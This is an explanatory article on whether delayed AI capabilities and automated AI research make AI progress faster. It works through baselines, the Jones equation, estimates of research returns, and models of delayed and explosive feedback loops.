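# Does a delayed AI capability, such as automating work to pay for more compute, make AI progress faster or only different?

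## What does it mean for a new AI capability to make AI progress faster?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends in part on what existing AI systems can already do. Suppose a company builds a system that can do paid office work. The company spends the revenue from that work on computer chips, and some years later it uses those chips to train a better system, which can do more paid work. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the same chain.

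Automating office work is an example of a lagged unlock, which is a use of AI that becomes possible at some level of capability and affects later AI progress only after a delay. Other examples are using AI to design chips, produce training data or carry out AI research, and the delays differ a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers can use improved AI software for further research almost immediately, whereas improved hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

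Such an unlock might not make progress faster. The money from office work might arrive just as older sources of growth run out, and then a chart of AI progress would show the same straight line as before. Or the money might go into the abilities that office customers pay for, at the expense of others. The natural way to judge whether progress is faster is to compare it with the baseline, the path AI progress would have taken without the unlock. Nobody can observe that path, which is a large part of why the question is hard to answer.

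### What goes into AI progress

Better AI comes from better algorithms, more computing power ("compute"), more or better data, and the people who do the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw these inputs as a network in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and ask how strongly each one affects the next. The lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and most of the others are university economists.

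Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, for one fixed target, the text-prediction performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. AI can raise efficiency further by proposing and testing better training methods.

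Compute has three uses. Training compute is used to train the models that a company releases, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including those that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. AI can increase all three kinds of compute by earning money to buy chips or by helping to design better ones. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with four times the training compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

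AI can write new training data, and in mathematics and programming it can also learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check whether they succeeded. AI can also already write much of human researchers' code and run some of their experiments, and it may eventually do the rest of their job.

How much these effects matter depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental compute brought 0.4% more algorithmic improvement, that elasticity would be 0.4. The returns to research are a related measure, equal to the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of the research effort that produced it. Some inputs may also be bottlenecks, which limit output however much a company adds of the others. For example, a lack of spare chips for experiments would fairly soon limit the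 progress a thousand AI programmers could make.

A feedback loop is any chain of effects through which better AI leads to still better AI. Its generation time is how long one pass around the loop takes, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers crucial but neglected. In the office-work example, one pass includes selling the work, ordering the chips, housing them in a data centre and training the next model.

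### Good's argument, and what it ran together

The best-known early version of the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

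In a less often quoted part of the paper, Good expected the machine to be enormously expensive and suspected that it would be hard to raise even a small fraction of its value before anyone had built it. He also guessed that, by about 1980, the achievements of humans and computers working closely together would encourage large grants for further development. Though he didn't use the term, Good was describing a lagged unlock, in which a modest capability impresses funders, who later pay for a better machine.

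Cunningham and colleagues disagree that a machine that can design a better machine would "unquestionably" produce an explosion. There is no explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if the loop of machines designing better machines runs into a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also separate four ideas that writers often treat as one.

By one definition, a feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies meet this weak condition, and AI has met it for a long time. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on computer chips, for example, but nobody thinks this alone made chips improve without limit.

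Full automation describes who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term "automatability", which means that AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least equivalent to those human researchers make. Companies might still employ humans after that point because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than its AI researchers' ability to find them.

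Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour or purchased compute. Whether this happens depends on the strength of the whole loop. Which inputs count as outside depends on where one draws the loop's boundary. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest models, the amount of compute is set from outside. In a later model, AI raises revenue, which buys compute, so compute is inside the loop. The same company, using AI to earn the money for its chips, might therefore count as self-sustaining in the wider model and as dependent on outside supplies in the narrower one.

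"Intelligence explosion" is the term used least consistently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it more loosely, for a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The looser sense is more useful for most purposes, since the infinity is a property of the equations. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality, and he shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The two definitions are still connected, because Chan and colleagues hold that an explosion from software alone requires self-sustaining acceleration.

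The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is even looser. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work with some AI help to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple or where the gains soon fizzle out. Someone who reports that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be claiming very little.

### Five things an unlock can do

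The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to measure the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score per model, with higher scores for models that do well on the harder tests. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. These units are arbitrary, so the number of points gained per year means nothing by itself, but a change in that number indicates faster or slower progress. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

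Suppose an index stands at 150 and rises by 15 points a year, and a new capability adds 5 points once and has no other effect. Five points are four months of progress at that pace, so the index reaches every later level four months early, but it still rises by 15 points a year. Better software for running existing models might work like this if the improvement could be made only once.

If the rate instead rises to 20 and stays there, the lead grows. The index reaches 165 three months early and 195 nine months early.

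Or the rate itself might grow by a fifth each year, from 15 points in the first year to 18 in the second and 21.6 in the third. Only this case fits the definition of accelerating progress in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. Under that definition, each step in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. The paper distinguishes this from an initial speed-up, such as the jump from 15 to 20. With these numbers, the accelerating index trails the one that jumped to 20 until late in the fourth year.

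The most confusing case is when the unlock prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress was about to slow from 15 index points a year to 10, perhaps because investors had reached the limit of what they would spend, and the unlock keeps it at 15. The chart shows a straight line, but progress is 50% faster than it would have been. After three years the index stands at 195 instead of 180.

Finally, an unlock can leave the total alone and change what the total consists of. Mathematics and programming might advance more quickly and other abilities more slowly, so that the index still gains its 15 points. After one, two and three years the five cases look like this:

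| Effect of the unlock | Index without the unlock | Index with the unlock |
|---|---|---|
| A single gain of 5 points | 165, 180, 195 | 170, 185, 200 |
| Rate rises from 15 to 20 | 165, 180, 195 | 170, 190, 210 |
| Rate grows by a fifth each year | 165, 180, 195 | 165, 183, 204.6 |
| Rate stays at 15 instead of falling to 10 | 160, 170, 180 | 165, 180, 195 |
| Same total, different abilities | 165, 180, 195 | 165, 180, 195 |

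A single gain and a lasting rise to 20 points a year both put the index at 170 after a year, so you can't tell them apart from one year-end reading. The unlock adds 5 points a year, or 15 points after three years, whether it produces the rise to 20 or prevents a slowdown, but only the rise shows up as a kink in the chart.

A single score also doesn't show changes in a model's mix of abilities. Epoch AI describes a model whose results on mathematics tests match an overall score of 160, while weaker results elsewhere keep its actual score at 155. Another model could score 155 with quite different strengths. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms and probably for other work that is easy to check, and broad capabilities, which matter across the economy. They call this division a strong simplification, and programming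 shows why, since it is easy to check and also earns a great deal of money. The distinction still matters for delayed capabilities, because AI needs only narrow capabilities to speed up AI research but broad ones to pay for its own chips by doing all kinds of office work. The two feedback loops can therefore run at very different speeds in the same company.

### Faster than what?

When the unlock avoids a slowdown, whether progress got faster depends on the baseline. Progress only continues at its past rate, but that is 5 points a year more than it would have been without the unlock.

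The second comparison answers a question about cause, but it requires a guess about a world that never existed. The first uses only data, but it implicitly assumes that the old trend would have continued without help. Past AI progress depended on inputs that were themselves growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. They also warn that shortages of power or capital could limit the growth of compute. If those inputs would otherwise have grown more slowly, a new capability that only preserves the trend has still had a substantial effect.

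Even people who agree to use past trends can pick different ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024. Since late 2024, however, the best score has followed a straight line. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, account for most of the difference. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Today's pace is therefore faster than the trend of 2022 and 2023 but continues the trend since the first reasoning models.

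Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on the scale used to measure it. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship held, a steady gain of 15 points a year would make the time horizon eight times as long every year, so the same progress would be constant in points but accelerate in hours.

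A METR report of November 2026 on Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows how much the estimated speed-up can depend on the baseline. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If the contributions simply add up, the rate without that extra AI use would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. Measured against that rate instead of the earlier one, the speed-up is about 1.6.

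Both numbers are uncertain. The earlier rate already included whatever help AI gave Anthropic's researchers before October 2025, so a baseline with no AI help would be lower and the speed-up larger. But METR cautioned, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in reply to the report that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by exactly how much (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He has better data than almost anyone, but he can't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that went without AI for a year.

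A long delay makes the comparison harder. If an AI system starts earning money and the chips it pays for train a model three years later, the baseline has to account for everything else that might have changed in between. The unlock will also have had no visible effect for most of that time, so a chart that ends too early would make it look like a failure.

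## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

The research loop is one of the fastest feedback loops, and economists have analyzed it most fully. They usually assume that a company's stock of compute stays fixed, and ask whether AI that finds better algorithms could, on its own, make algorithmic efficiency grow faster and faster. Companies actually keep buying chips, but holding compute fixed shows how much acceleration would come from the research alone.

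### The Jones equation

Most of these analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), researchers have since used it for particular technologies such as computer hardware.

The equation is easiest to build up from a simpler one. Suppose each researcher adds a fixed percentage to algorithmic efficiency every year. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, L for the amount of research labour and θ for a constant that sets the scale. Then

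growth rate of A = θ × L

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth indefinitely.

Jones's equation adds two corrections. One is an exponent on L, called λ (lambda), which allows for the fact that researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work and can't always split a problem into parts to work on at the same time. If λ is 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many researchers to double the growth rate.

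Ideas also get harder to find. As Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out, AI researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already used up some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. An exponent called β (beta) measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. If β is 1, the same staff improves efficiency at only half the old rate once efficiency has doubled. The full equation is

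growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a laboratory that wants to keep its growth rate steady has to quadruple its staff every time efficiency doubles. Efficiency then doubles once for every two doublings of research effort, so the returns to research are 0.5. Whenever growth is steady like this, the returns equal λ divided by β, the ratio economists call r. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, without measuring duplication and difficulty separately.

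Whenever β is above zero, a human staff of fixed size produces slower and slower growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that this matches what happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same pattern.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If better methods halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. L is then proportional to A, and Chan and colleagues substitute one for the other in the Jones equation:

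growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is another constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates with no new chips and no new people. Ideas still get harder to find, but the AI workforce grows more than fast enough to compensate. Some papers give the equation for the yearly gain in A instead of its growth rate. The exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if that exponent is greater than 1. Both conditions are equivalent to r being greater than 1.

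A company could also use its more efficient methods to train more capable AI researchers rather than run more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that research output would rise in the same proportion, but they call this assumption "potentially questionable".

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies only if AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general rule, based on tracing the effects of a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency around the loop. Suppose the rise makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability makes algorithms improve 1.2% faster. The strength of the loop is the product of those elasticities, 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. Higher efficiency also directly affects how easily people find the next improvement. The elasticity for this effect is 1 − β in the Jones equation. If it is 0.2, adding it to 0.6 gives a total of 0.8.

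If the total is below 1, growth fades when outside inputs stay fixed. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates. In this example, AI would have to become useful enough in research to raise the 1.2 above 1.6. Because the elasticities multiply, a low value for any one of them reduces the total. An AI system could be an excellent programmer and still have little effect if better programs barely improved the next model.

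The simpler condition, that r must be greater than 1, assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the rule so that r, multiplied by the percentage increase in total research effort from 1% more algorithmic efficiency, must be greater than 1. At full automation, that percentage is assumed to be 1. If AI does only part of the work and the percentage is 0.5, r must be greater than 2. An estimate of r slightly above 1 is therefore not evidence that progress is already accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026 puts the loop below the threshold.

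Elasticities can also change, so an acceleration may stop. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if the improved process needed no compute at all. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, and therefore expect temporary "growth spurts".

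### One case on each side of the threshold

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple numerical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers its software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two AI researchers. Every later doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the one before, but there are also twice as many researchers to write them. In one version each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes one and a half times as many. Continuing their example to a fourth doubling gives these figures:

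| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fading: papers needed | Fading: months | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the number of papers needed grows less than twofold and fades if it grows more. The value of r is about 0.6 in the fading version and about 1.7 in the accelerating one. If the acceleration never stopped, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so at some point the example has to stop describing real machines.

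The fading version still multiplies efficiency by 16 in a little over 16 months. Forethought gives a more realistic case, in which r is 0.7 and AI software first doubles one month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to a year of today's progress from software, hardware and spending combined. Full automation could therefore put AI well ahead of its baseline without self-sustaining acceleration. If r were 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

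The speed of the first doubling depends on how many automated researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's compute could support about 20 million automated researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, they estimate 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

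That estimate assumes that an AI researcher as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought considers a less favourable possibility, in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The paper roughly estimates that automation would shorten the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two months. It is easier to defend the claim that automation would speed up progress than any figure for how much. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with ten times fewer human researchers, so it is hard to believe that adding a great many more would have no effect.

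### How large are the returns to software research?

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024. Programmers can run old and new versions against each other, so they can measure fairly accurately how much less computing power the new ones need to play equally well. The central estimate was about 0.83. Tadepalli calculates a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from the published error, so the chess data don't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

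Research effort is much harder to measure than chess performance. Erdil and colleagues ask whether to count only the people working on the best chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in effort means a lower estimate of r. Both counts leave out the growing amount of compute for experiments. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no available measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. That assumption is implausible, so this result is a sign of how little we can learn from the data.

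Eth and Davidson used Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software. For image recognition, the most likely value was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. They also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. Forethought advises taking that number with "an especially large grain of salt".

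The paper's best guess from there depends heavily on judgement. Most of these estimates count only the compute saved in training a system to a given level. Eth and Davidson thought that later improvements, such as better fine-tuning and better tools around a model, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might plausibly double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for their experiments. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they are as large as the differences between the original estimates, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

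More recent work gives similar results. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The whole 90% interval was above 1 only for language models. The estimates are also less independent than their number suggests, since several use computer vision and researchers at Epoch AI did much of the work.

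Chan and colleagues describe errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Counting paper authors, as Ho and Whitfill did, misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Leaving out improvements made after the main training run makes r look too low. The most serious problem is probably that compute and algorithms improved together, so researchers may have credited algorithms with gains that depended on more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more at large scale than at small scale.

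One set of experiments indicates how big this error could be. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the scale of leading models. According to Tadepalli, innovations that work better at larger scale accounted for 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which leaves about 2.6-fold for everything else. Counting only that remainder would put r far below 1, which is too pessimistic because a company with a fixed but very large stock of compute could still discover innovations that work at that size. The experiments do show that estimates from a period of rapidly growing compute are weak evidence about a period without such growth.

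### How fast and how far

If r is above 1, the rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, the estimated pace of recent software progress, they find that progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half. The calculation doesn't include any initial jump from the arrival of millions of AI researchers, which would make progress faster still.

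But a λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times faster, even though the exponent is supposed to allow for duplicated work. Tadepalli's model rules out any value above 1. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. The gain in software efficiency needed to reach it changes more, from about 360-fold in Chan and colleagues' version to nearly 4,000-fold with λ at 1, with no change in chips in either case.

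Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Tadepalli lists their central estimate as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. If λ is 1, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling take 89% as long as the last, so the acceleration is self-sustaining but gradual. Progress becomes ten times faster only after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. With an r of 3.6, that speedup takes fewer than five doublings. With an r of 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the one before, and the extra progress soon ends.

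So the result depends a good deal on how much better software can get before it approaches a physical limit, where r must fall to zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. It also expects developers to train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that more efficient ways of learning exist. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but we can't tell from them whether there is room for a 360-fold gain or a millionfold one.

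### More copies or better researchers?

All the calculations so far measure research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this treats a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Chan and colleagues also doubt that a crowd of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, but they conclude that gains in capability could count for more than the equation allows, which would make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli's model instead adds a condition that progress has to meet.

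The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and has unlimited compute for them. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, research output could be at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If the tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the limit would be twice what the staff would produce alone.

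Greater efficiency can't raise that ceiling, because people still have to do the other half of the work. Greater capability raises it, but without gains in efficiency, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli shows that acceleration sustains itself only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both, meaning that efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks must each double more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The slower of the two eventually determines how progress behaves.

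Using past data, Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07. Efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year, the average of four estimates, while research staff doubled about 1.24 times. For capability, Tadepalli starts with the growth of METR's time horizon and counts only the 46% that another study attributes to software. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test to work out how much research a longer horizon would automate. Each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that only humans can do, which gives returns of 3.45.

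Both numbers are above 1, but they are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. That figure depends on the ranges chosen and on the model being right, so, as Tadepalli points out, it isn't the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the combinations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring more accurately how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance would therefore help settle the question more than better measurements of anything else in the model.

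The high estimate for capability is more doubtful than the calculation implies, because METR's test tasks may not reflect how AI researchers spend their working hours. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, which would be a better basis, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli also admits that the original objection still partly applies. Within a single task, the model still treats doing the work brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. It therefore leaves out the possibility that AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue could cause an explosion by itself. The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, so it can't describe a laboratory that has automated everything.

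### What else could weaken the loop

Chan and colleagues combine these arguments into a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Better chips have sped up only part of chip design, because people still did much of the work. If AI takes over a growing share of research, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

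Researchers have measured only one obstacle to this acceleration in any detail, diminishing returns, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it probably wouldn't prevent an explosion. The estimates of r depend so much on a period of growing compute that it seems safer to say the evidence leans toward that conclusion. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested the underlying equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question.

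There is less evidence about the other obstacles. Experiments might need ever more compute, and outside fields like programming, improving AI may require real-world data that is slow and expensive to collect. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and three co-authors that automation could still lead to an explosion if it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware research. This fits Tadepalli's finding that progress can accelerate while humans still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

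Finally, some steps take time however many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and the model can't help with research until then. The equations in this section ignore that delay and assume that every improvement contributes to research immediately. The delay matters a great deal for their most extreme predictions, because Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time for each pass around the loop rapidly shrinks towards zero.

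## What does a delay do to a feedback loop?

A feedback loop's strength, which is how much one improvement contributes to later ones, is separate from its delay, which is how long that contribution takes to arrive. An AI system that rewrites its own instructions can finish a pass around its loop in seconds but gain very little. A loop through new data centres or chip factories might be much stronger, but each pass takes years.

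In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) measures a feedback loop's strength by dividing the gain in research productivity from better AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The threshold for this ratio is 1, as it is for r at full automation. The ratio doesn't include the delay, so a loop that amplifies improvements with a one-month delay also amplifies them with a ten-year delay.

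But the delay limits how fast the loop can amplify a lead. If the ratio is 1.5, a small lead can grow at most 1.5-fold per pass, however much money and staff a company adds. Doubling the lead therefore takes at least ten months with the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes in most scenarios, and at least five years with a three-year delay. So a loop can be strong enough to amplify itself long before the effect is visible on a chart.

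### The simplest delayed loop

Suppose that AI capability grows each year in proportion to what it was T years ago, because AI systems did the work back then and the results are only arriving now. Write A for capability and k for the strength of the loop:

yearly gain in A = k × (A as it was T years ago)

After a while, growth settles at a steady exponential rate, g. At that rate, capability T years ago was e^(−gT) times today's level, where e is about 2.718. So

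g = k × e^(−gT)

The table gives the equation's solutions for k = 1 per year. They are not estimates of real AI progress.

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Time for capability to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 15 months |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 24 months |
| 10 years | 0.17 | 48 months |

The delay slows growth but doesn't stop it. Even with a ten-year delay, capability still doubles every four years. This is because when growth is slow, capability ten years ago wasn't so far below today's, so the contribution arriving now is still fairly large.

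With a three-year delay, doubling the loop's strength raises the growth rate from 0.35 to 0.48, whereas without a delay it would double the rate. Halving the delay instead also raises the growth rate to 0.48. So a company with a slow loop might gain as much from shortening it as from strengthening it.

A delayed loop also contributes less when everything else is growing quickly, so it can do a lot to sustain slow progress but very little to speed up fast progress. If capability would grow at a rate of 0.1 a year without the loop, adding the loop with a three-year delay raises the rate to about 0.4. If the baseline rate is 1 instead, the same loop raises it only to about 1.04. At that pace, capability three years ago was less than a twentieth of today's, so the results arriving now come from work done by far less capable AI systems. Without a delay, the loop would add 1 to the growth rate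 in both cases.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) contains a similar calculation for a whole economy after full automation. In it, investments take time to become useful, probably a few years, which lowers the growth rate to roughly 60% of what it would be if they were useful immediately.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In this simple loop, each pass multiplies capability by the same factor. The research loop could be more explosive, because each pass might multiply capability by more than the last. Ord distinguishes two kinds of growth that are faster than exponential. Singular growth has a vertical asymptote, meaning that the curve rises past every finite height before a particular date. The other kind eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite on every date.

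The equations in the previous section can't produce the second kind because they make the yearly gain in A proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1, even 1.001, gives a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that if the yearly gain is A × log(A) instead, the growth rate keeps rising but capability never becomes infinite. Few functions behave like this, and Ord would consider them little more than an interesting footnote if feedback were instant.

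When each pass through the loop takes time, however, growth normally has no asymptote. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and the gain is always A squared. If the feedback is instantaneous and the gain is per year, capability becomes infinite after one year. If each pass takes a year and adds A squared only at the end, capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the next four. Capability grows extremely fast but stays finite, because only five passes fit into five years and each adds a finite amount.

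### Ord's theorem

Real passes vary in length, and better AI might make them shorter. Ord therefore uses what he calls a time-embedded difference equation, which lists the capability after each pass and the generation time of each pass. Adding up the generation times gives the date each pass ends, and capability stays at its old level until then.

Ord proves that growth of this kind has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

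- The generation times of infinitely many passes add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- Capability eventually exceeds every finite level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes through the loop can end before any given date. Each pass adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a ceiling, it stays finite however many passes are completed. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many passes end before some date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

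Generation times can approach zero without meeting the Zeno condition. If the passes take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the first million take just over 14 years, but the total grows without limit as more passes are added. The total is finite if each pass takes half as long as the one before.

Ord illustrates the second pattern with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and do all the work of making those computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. Continuing this way, the doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

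The example works only because faster computers shorten every part of each pass through the loop. Ord points out that chip progress has needed growing amounts of labour and money, and that there are limits to how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation of chips.

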